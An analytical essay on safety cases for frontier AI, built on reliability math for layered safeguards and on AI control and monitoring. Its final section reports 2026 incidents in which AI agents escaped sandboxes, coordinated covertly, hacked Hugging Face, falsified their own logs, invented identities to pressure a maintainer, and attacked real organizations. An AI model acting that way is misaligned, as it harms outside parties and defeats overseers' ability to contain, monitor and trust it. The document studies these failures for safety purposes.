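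### A safeguard simple enough to be perfect

One way to avoid estimating the covariance works only if one of the safeguards is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed it from the problem of assessing the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

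Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never suffer a critical failure through a fault in its design, however long it operates. Engineers cannot be certain of this, but they can give a probability that the system is imperfect. (Hardware also wears out, which Littlewood and Rushby treat as a separate and better understood problem.)

Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly selected demand, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect. The argument then goes as follows:

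- Harm requires both systems to fail on the same demand.
- The simple system can fail only if it is imperfect.
- To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.
- The probability that both fail is then at most the probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect, which is pA × pB.

The multiplication in the last step is valid, although it would not be for two ordinary failure rates. A complex program's failure is evidence that the current demand is hard, and a hard demand is more likely to make another fallible program fail. But whether the simple system contains a fault does not depend on the current demand, so if pA and pB are known, a failure of the complex system gives no further information about whether the simple one is perfect.

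The drawback is that engineers get no credit for a simple system that has a fault but usually works. Testing can support an estimate of pA, down to about one in 10,000, but an estimate of pB has to come mainly from analysis of the whole design, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. A proof is not enough by itself, because the specification may be wrong.

### How doubt makes the safeguards dependent again

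Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. If the complex system fails in testing, for example, assessors may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the reactor's requirements, and the developers of the simple system may have misunderstood them in the same way.

Suppose assessors see a 1% chance of such a misunderstanding, which would make both systems useless. If there is no misunderstanding, they believe that the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and that the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Averaged over both possibilities, the complex system's failure probability is about 1.1%, and the simple system's probability of imperfection is about 2%. Multiplying these averages gives about one in 4,600. The correct bound is about one in 100, because nearly all the risk comes from the case in which both systems are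 useless.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore account for shared doubts separately. The bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB, where C is the probability of a fault common to both systems and assessors' best estimates replace the true values. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value for C. With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000. Reducing both pA and pB to one in 10,000 would only about halve the total, because it cannot fall below C, just as stray voltage sets a lower limit in Fowler's fuze.

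An incident in February 2005 shows how such a fault can arise. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control. It gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could generate a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, so even a perfect monitor would not have helped. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the emergency to a mistaken idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health, which had entered the requirements for more than one part of the system.

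### When somebody chooses the inputs

All the failure rates so far assume that demands arrive more or less at random. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) defines a program's failure set as all the demands it cannot handle. The program's failure rate is the probability that the next demand falls in that set, so it depends on how demands are selected as well as on the program. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that a program is totally unreliable if all the demands come from its failure set.

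An adversary can look for the rare inputs that make a safeguard fail. One program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on only two of the million inputs. An adversary who knew one of those two could make the program fail every time, however low its average failure rate.

The two programs that both fail once in 10,000 random inputs fail more often against an attacker. An attacker who knows only which inputs are hard, and sends only those, defeats each program 10% of the time and both together 1% of the time. An attacker who also has copies of the programs can do better by testing inputs in private until one defeats both, which should take about 100 hard inputs. In 1984, Knight and Leveson needed 15 computers and several months to run a million inputs through their programs. A modern attacker could do this much faster, and could then reuse a successful input repeatedly.

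The table compares this pair with a design that replaces one of the programs with a simple, possibly perfect safeguard. The figures are based on an assumed 1% chance that this safeguard is imperfect, and they leave out doubts that apply to both safeguards.

| How the inputs are selected | Two fallible programs both fail | Fallible program and possibly perfect safeguard both fail |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 100,000 |
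| Only hard inputs | 1 in 100 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| By searching for an input that defeats both | Always, if the search succeeds | At most a 1 in 100 chance that such an input exists |

Setting pA to 1 in Littlewood and Rushby's argument gives the last row. The bound is then pB, and it holds whatever the attacker sends, because no input can make a perfect safeguard fail. This is a considerable advantage over two fallible programs, whose protection can fall to zero.

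The remaining 1% is the chance that the simple safeguard has a fault, not the share of attacks that succeed. No input will work if there is no fault, but an attacker who finds one may succeed every time. An attacker may also stop looking for difficult inputs and target something the analysis took for granted, such as a sensor, a power supply or the person who can switch the safeguard off. The value of C from an analysis of accidents is therefore probably too low for a system under attack.

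Probability is still useful because defenders don't know what an attacker will discover or try. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that a probabilistic approach is valid for security and that some basic insights from reliability modeling carry over. But a defender has to estimate how hard it is to find an input that defeats every safeguard, which random testing doesn't measure. Defenders can reduce an attacker's chances by limiting the number of attempts, as the coded locks on nuclear weapons do, and by denying the attacker a copy to practice on.

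Inputs can also become harder for a safeguard to handle even when nobody is attacking the system. If engineers penalize a learned controller during training whenever a monitor intervenes, the training may favor dangerous actions that the monitor misses over those it catches. The monitor's failure rate on randomly selected actions would then underestimate its failure rate on the actions the trained controller takes. A language model that checks another model's work is in a similar position, since the other model produces all the work being checked.

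## Frontier AI safety cases that assume a possibly misaligned model

For developers of frontier AI, another reason to distrust good test results is that the system may recognize it is being tested. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues ends its developers did not intend, might behave well whenever it detects a test. Even a million clean trials would then be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. In the bound 3/n + w, where w is the share of use in untested conditions, w would include every situation the model can distinguish from a test.

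Some developers try to argue for safety without first establishing that a model is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could not yet "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During research, OpenAI relies heavily on restricting what its models can access and do.

### Four kinds of argument

The usual starting point is *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen published in 2024. The paper describes four types of argument that a developer could use to justify the claim that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe.

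| Argument | Claim | What developers must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | What the model can do |
| Control | The safeguards around the model would stop it from causing one | What the model can do against those safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will behave safely | What the model will do |
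| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | Whether the advisers are honest and competent |

Control is the consequence-based argument. A developer who makes it accepts that the model may try to cause harm and could succeed without safeguards. The developer can set the probability of a demand on those safeguards to 1, which means assuming that the model will try to cause harm.

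An inability argument also avoids the question of intent. It resembles the physical containment that US launch rules allow for rockets, except that developers have to infer a model's limits from its performance in tests, while engineers can calculate a rocket's range from its fuel. Inability is becoming harder to claim. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical, the top level on its scale of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI classed the model at that level in September.

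Trustworthiness is a behavior-based argument. So is deference, since a developer who relies on AI advisers is predicting how those advisers will behave.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the list as models became more powerful. On this view, control is a temporary argument for models that are dangerous but still weaker than the safeguards around them.

Later authors have mostly kept the distinction between changing the model and restricting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists inability, control and alignment arguments; the alignment arguments roughly match trustworthiness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats behavioral alignment separately from detection, intervention and access control in its guide *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

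### Building a control argument

The argument can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A company might, for example, want to use a new model internally to write code and run experiments.

The developer first lists the harms the model could cause, such as attacking outside computers or corrupting the company's research, and then lists the channels through which it could cause them. The developer assigns at least one safeguard to each channel and tests every safeguard.

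| Channel | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Containment on machines with no route to the internet | People and models try to reach the outside |
| Accounts and credentials | Permissions for the current task only | Testers attempt actions beyond the task |
| Code that other people will run | Automated monitoring and human review | Testers plant flaws and count how many get through |
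| Data used to train other models | Records of each use, so that staff can remove the data | Staff trace and remove a marked batch |
| Continued operation | Alerts and shutdown | Testers stage an alert and time the stop |

In the last step, the developer combines the results into a claim that harm stays below a stated limit whatever the model intends.

Containment means technical limits on what the model can reach. Complete containment would make the model useless, just as a nuclear weapon would be useless if its exclusion region had no gate. People have to read the model's answers and run its code, so those channels must stay open. Human reviewers can guard them only as far as they have the time and independent information to find mistakes, and even then automation bias can weaken their review.

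Testers stage harmful actions for the safeguards to stop, much as Auto GCAS testers deliberately flew at the ground. If the safeguards stop all of 300 staged actions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards still requires that they fail independently, which is doubtful when one language model monitors another, because different models often make the same mistakes.

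Monitoring also takes time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the model runs for an hour after the concern surfaces. In that hour, a thousand agents each acting once every ten seconds would take 360,000 actions. Containment has to hold for at least that long, just as a destruct line must allow for the distance a rocket flies before it breaks up.

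Pausing sooner would cause more interruptions. Suppose a monitor checks ten million actions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. Staff would have to review 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take 500 hours at 30 minutes each. OpenAI reduces this load by having classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short unit of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The automated investigators become part of the safeguard, so the safety case should account for their mistakes too.

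### Why a stopped attempt should end the run

In a fuze, assuming a 100% chance of a false firing signal is the worst case, because a closed barrier stays closed however many signals arrive. A monitor that catches each attempt with some probability is different. Suppose it misses one harmful action in 1,000, with separate chances on each attempt. If the model can keep trying, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is

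1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

If the first detected attempt ends the run, the chance of success is only one in 1,000, because the first attempt either gets through or stops everything. If 1,000 copies each make one attempt and a detection pauses only the copy responsible, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63%. The pause therefore has to stop every other copy that might act in the same way before it makes its attempt.

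Under OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This is a safer default than waiting for a decision, although the model keeps running until the deadline. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads.

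In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi criticized how the guidelines treat failed attempts, and wanted an incident to count from the moment of intent or attempt, even if a safeguard prevents the harm or the model abandons the attempt. That is sound engineering practice for any attempt that staff can identify. Like terminated flights on a test range, stopped attempts show how often the safeguards had to work, which a developer who counted only completed harms would not learn.

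### What the companies rely on

OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

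The guidelines combine both kinds of argument. To support the behavioral argument, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating and track whether a model recognizes tests, with thresholds that block further progress. To limit the consequences of misbehavior, they should attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. The value of this authorization gate depends on what those managers know about the run.

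Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The Indian Express reports a recommendation to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards during training. If the graders saw it, training could reward a model for leaving suspicious plans out of its reasoning while still acting on them. The monitor would then find fewer problems even though the model was no safer.

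The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI's November post covers more stages, and the company changes how much it relies on each argument as a model advances. During training, when alignment is less certain, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it no longer gives frontier models in training live internet access. As models gain broader access, alignment becomes "increasingly important", along with controls on the wider system.

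This is understandable, because a coding agent on a customer's computer needs files, tools and often a network connection. But the argument then relies more on the model's behavior when more people are exposed to its mistakes, a limitation that fuzes also have after arming.

OpenAI also uses bad conduct as a reason not to release a model. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes acted without the user's permission. Withholding a model for bad conduct is easier to defend than using good conduct to justify a release, because bad conduct in a test shows that the model can behave that way, while good conduct may be limited to the test.

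OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into tiers for each type of risk. The tiers for loss of control depend on a model's capabilities, particularly its ability to evade monitoring, and not on whether it has tried to. OpenAI then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the safeguards. If it is not, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework mainly covers models released to outside users, but it also covers some internal uses that could let a model get around oversight.

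OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. This is important because a model that never leaves the company can still cause harm through the company's own network.

Google DeepMind took a similar approach in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the first threshold when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that nobody could rule out it seriously undermining human control without further safeguards. The proposed safeguard was automated monitoring of the model's reasoning. A model reaches the second threshold when that monitoring is no longer enough, and the company said that what to do then was a matter for research. In September 2025, it extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments.

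Anthropic has relied more on claims about the model itself. Its policy in 2025 required an "affirmative case" for models able to automate much of its research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that the case had to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work, a risk the company judged very low but not negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. The first claim is about trustworthiness, while the second combines inability with control. Anthropic did not consider these general claims sufficient, so it also examined specific routes to sabotage one by one.

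The table separates the claims in these documents by what they depend on.

| Document | Claims that rest on safeguards | Claims that rest on the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines, 2026 | Sandboxes, live monitoring and automatic pauses limit harm | Training and alignment tests make misbehavior less likely |
| OpenAI's November post, 2026 | Isolation and monitoring contain models in training | Evidence of aligned behavior supports wider access |
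| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | Safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Capability tests place the model in the right tier |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Monitoring of reasoning would reveal attempts to undermine control | The model is not yet stealthy enough to defeat the monitoring |
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Detection limits what sabotage could achieve | The model has no consistent dangerous goals and limited skill at sabotage |

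None of these documents makes a pure control argument, and they give outsiders little with which to check their claims. Stelling and colleagues, who work with the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the researchers judged safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". The study measured written commitments, not practice, and it predates OpenAI's changes of 2026. But the missing limits still matter. Fuze designers have a pre-launch limit of one in a million, whereas OpenAI's governance framework defines the harms it covers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, without giving a maximum probability for them.

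### A simulation in which assuming the worst costs little

A government test from September 2026 shows the drawback of declining to predict a model's behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were outside the model's scope.

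The rate without safeguards is the right one for this purpose, because it estimates the probability of a demand. Suppose a developer then adds safeguards that miss one such attack in 1,000. Using the measured rate, the probability of harm per run is

0.292 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/3,400.

If the developer makes no claim about the model and sets the probability of a demand to 1, the result is one in 1,000, and the estimated harm rises by a factor of about 3.4 (1/0.292).

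To make up for this, the safeguards would have to miss no more than one attack in 3,400. Testers would need to stage about 10,000 attacks without a miss to show that, compared with 3,000 for the original figure. If they can automate the attacks, the extra work is modest.

A developer relying on the 29.2% rate would have to show that it also applies to other tasks and later versions, and that the model had not behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. AISI's result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. Using that figure to predict Astra's behavior would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 4.6, a larger error than the factor of 3.4 that comes from assuming an attack in every run. A company that makes many runs has to expect an attack even if the 29.2% rate is right, since the chance of at least one in ten runs is about 97%.

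The cost of assuming the worst depends on how well the model behaves.

| Case | Probability of a demand per run | Increase in estimated harm from assuming certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in the simulation | 29.2% | 3.4 times |
| Sol in the simulation | 6.3% | 16 times |
| Hypothetical better model | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| Hypothetical very reliable model | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 times |

Most ordinary tasks probably resemble the lower rows more than the simulation, because they offer little opportunity for an attack. Predictions of the model's behavior could then contribute a great deal, if the developer could support them. Training can also reduce the rate of attacks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own ends, from over 10% to under 1%.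 A tenfold reduction in demands on the safeguards is as useful as making the safeguards ten times better, but only if the reduction also holds outside tests.

### Predicting capability instead of intent

The main objection to the control argument is that it replaces one difficult prediction with another. The developer no longer has to know the model's goals, but still has to know its capabilities, because the safeguards must hold against its best attempt to subvert them.

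Fuzes and nuclear weapons largely avoid this problem because faulty triggers and fires do not adapt to the safeguards against them. An AI model, however, may find a weakness that its testers missed, and its successor will probably be better at finding such weaknesses. Setting the probability of a demand to 1 accounts for how often the model misbehaves, but does not account for how skillfully it does so.

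Let f be the rate at which safeguards fail against attackers as capable as those in the tests, and t the probability that the model is more capable than those attackers. To be cautious, assume that a more capable model always succeeds. The probability that the safeguards fail is then at most about f + t. If f is one in 1,000 and t is 1%, the total is 1.1%. Reducing f to one in 10,000 lowers the total only to about 1.01%. More tests against the same attackers do not change t, so the estimate cannot fall below t, just as a shared cause of failure sets a lower limit for two locks.

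Estimating t is hard because the control argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and capability tests give only a lower bound. A model that fails a task may still be capable of it, because testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have concealed its ability. OpenAI's governance framework accordingly treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound.

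One of developers' replies is to use the models as attackers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their containment, reach the internet or contact agents that should be isolated from them. Its September guidelines also recommend using versions of the model saved during the training run, after a safety analysis, so that the attackers improve along with the model. This is the best available way to reduce t, and is far more relevant than testing a sandbox against last year's model. This method works less well if the attacking model is misaligned, because the model might not report every gap it finds, so human attackers and outside evaluators are a useful check.

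OpenAI also leaves a margin. According to its governance framework, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This makes t smaller, but nobody can tell by how much because developers lack a good measure of a model's ability to defeat safeguards.

Another reply is to add more layers of safeguards. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it extended monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools. Layers help if defeating each one takes different skills. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, may help a model escape a sandbox but not hide a plan from a monitor. But both skills tend to improve with general capability, so all the layers may become less effective at once as models get stronger.

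In the second of OpenAI's three loss-of-control tiers, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, and they describe capabilities, so a model could reach the third and still behave well. At the third tier, a control argument that depended on monitoring would have failed, and only the parts that rest on containment might still hold.

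A more radical response is to limit capability itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before a model passes each threshold. The first threshold's criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. Altman and Brockman also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

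This addresses the objection directly, because t stays small if developers hold capability at a level their safeguards can handle. But capability is again hard to measure. OpenAI proposes to base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues, together with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity values are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

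Predicting what a model can do is still probably easier than predicting what it intends. Testers can reward a model for trying hard and repeat the test with better tools, while its aims may become visible only in situations nobody has tested. Some safeguards also depend less than others on the capability estimate. Cutting a computing cluster off from the internet blocks every plan that needs the internet, including plans nobody has imagined, provided the barrier has no gaps. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends more on the estimate because it has to recognize the plan.

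### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the field that invented safety cases, think AI developers use the term without adopting enough of the method. Developers justify safety cases by their success in industries such as nuclear power, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless developers also adopt those industries' techniques. They add that none of the AI safety-case research they surveyed had undergone formal peer review.

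Their main criticism is that much of this work begins only after the model exists. Developers test a finished system, find no unacceptable danger and conclude that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and flight tests are only one step in that process. In established practice, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system leaves service.

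OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports them. When it raised security standards in the summer, it had to isolate code more strictly, remove vulnerable shared services and rebuild its model training environments. Help Net Security reported that many workloads stayed on hold until their environments met the new standards, with significant costs and delays. Requiring containment in the original design would have cost less.

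The September guidelines partly address the complaint by moving the safety case into training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the argument into separate cases for separate stages, and this objection applies to the guidelines because they cover only reinforcement learning. A flaw from an earlier stage can pass into a finished model and appear only when someone gives the model new tools. OpenAI's November post does require a safety review before each new stage, and its governance framework calls for staff to record foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument might fail. These steps bring the argument closer to one that continues throughout a model's life, provided that reviewers reopen it when conditions change.

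Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis weak. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model with a badly specified goal might cause smaller harms first, and it is unclear whether the same fault counts as a hazard only once the expected damage is large enough. In a control argument, a safeguard designed for catastrophes may miss the minor incidents that would reveal its gaps.

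The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, goes further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete and that frontier AI may produce outcomes nobody could have expected. AI developers can avoid relying on such a list where they block whole channels, as OpenAI does with the internet during training and as nuclear weapon designers did with the exclusion region. Blocking can't prevent harm through channels that must stay open, so the safety argument for those channels still depends on someone having thought of the harm.

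## AI containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each discovered that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had acted against real companies or people on the internet during tests. All three were measuring how well models could attack computers. They had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, because a filtered model would not show its full ability. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it makes it almost certain that the barrier around the test will be needed, because a model instructed to break into a machine will try to. The safety of everyone outside the test then depends almost entirely on that barrier.

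### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI relied on sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal server, made by another company, to fetch packages. This server was the gate in the barrier, like the strong link in a nuclear weapon, which opens only to one fixed pattern. But the server had to interpret many kinds of request from agents that might be looking for one it would mishandle.

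According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent whose task OpenAI had accidentally made impossible tried in May to reach the internet through a server and failed. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for each other on the server, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet.

Staff missed several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

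| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents kept their access to the server |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning, which they traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the server | Staff rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
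| 19 July | Unusual activity by the server's accounts | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the decisions that followed were inadequate. Even if a monitor catches 99% of attempts, only about half are stopped if staff halt the run after half of its alerts.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and they later exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI's timeline lists three blocked attempts on the new server before one succeeded. Even if those three attempts had been a random sample, blocking them all would have shown with 95% confidence only that the barrier's failure rate was at most 63%.

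Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 production systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and correlating those signals revealed the attack, SecurityBrief UK reported. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the company's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. OpenAI made the connection a week later, nine days after the break-in began, because of an alert about a separate attack by agents on its own systems.

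### Agents that were supposed to work alone

OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two from METR (an independent organization that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent from the others, but the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

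Once the agents were no longer isolated from each other, every other gap became more dangerous. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. There is a 63% chance that at least one will find it. If the agents cannot communicate, only one escapes on average, but if they share what they find, all of them can escape whenever one finds a way out. A developer who tested agents one at a time would badly underestimate the harm.

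The agents' motive was also hard to foresee. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Few hazard analysts would have listed this sequence of events, but a barrier without gaps would have stopped it whatever the motive.

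Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. If both are right, monitors must use logs that the agent cannot write to.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information from the published account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigators concentrated on about a week in July. They had six days on site and did not check OpenAI's own report or its planned repairs. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they indicate it. Their evidence about the agents' behavior is therefore fairly strong, but the account of the missed warnings comes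 almost entirely from OpenAI.

### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had relied on isolation that did not exist. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it was using.

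Staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations.

| Model | What it did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | No safeguard; the model continued after recognizing that the target was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | The public registry's security systems removed the package, which was online for about an hour |
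| Internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organizations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

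Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who examined 1,000 typical runs would have had a 96% chance of finding nothing wrong. Each of the six became a breach because there was no barrier to stop it. Isolation that failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed would have reduced the breach rate to about one in 23.5 million runs, if its failures were independent of the models' behavior.

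The misunderstanding also weakened the models' own restraint. Anthropic's prompt suggested that the exercise was sealed, which gave the models less reason to hold back. The same mistake therefore undermined both the consequence-based argument (the model cannot get out) and the behavior-based one (it will not attack real companies).

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the internal test model best and Opus 4.7 worst. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

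### AISI's runs on the live internet

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of it, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong it was.

AISI relied largely on the models' training to protect people on the internet. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates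 of stable rates, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

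The maintainer had advantages that the Patriot crew of 2003 lacked. The maintainer could inspect the code directly instead of relying on the agent's description of it, and had more than a minute to decide. Refusing the change left the project as it was. The agent could argue and invent supporters, but it could not approve its own change. The authorization gate worked, with information and authority separate from the agent's.

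AISI had not chosen the maintainer, tested the review or relied on it as a safeguard, and another project might have accepted the code. By AISI's own account, the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI was much faster than the two companies to notice what was happening. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked the agents earlier.

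### What the failures had in common

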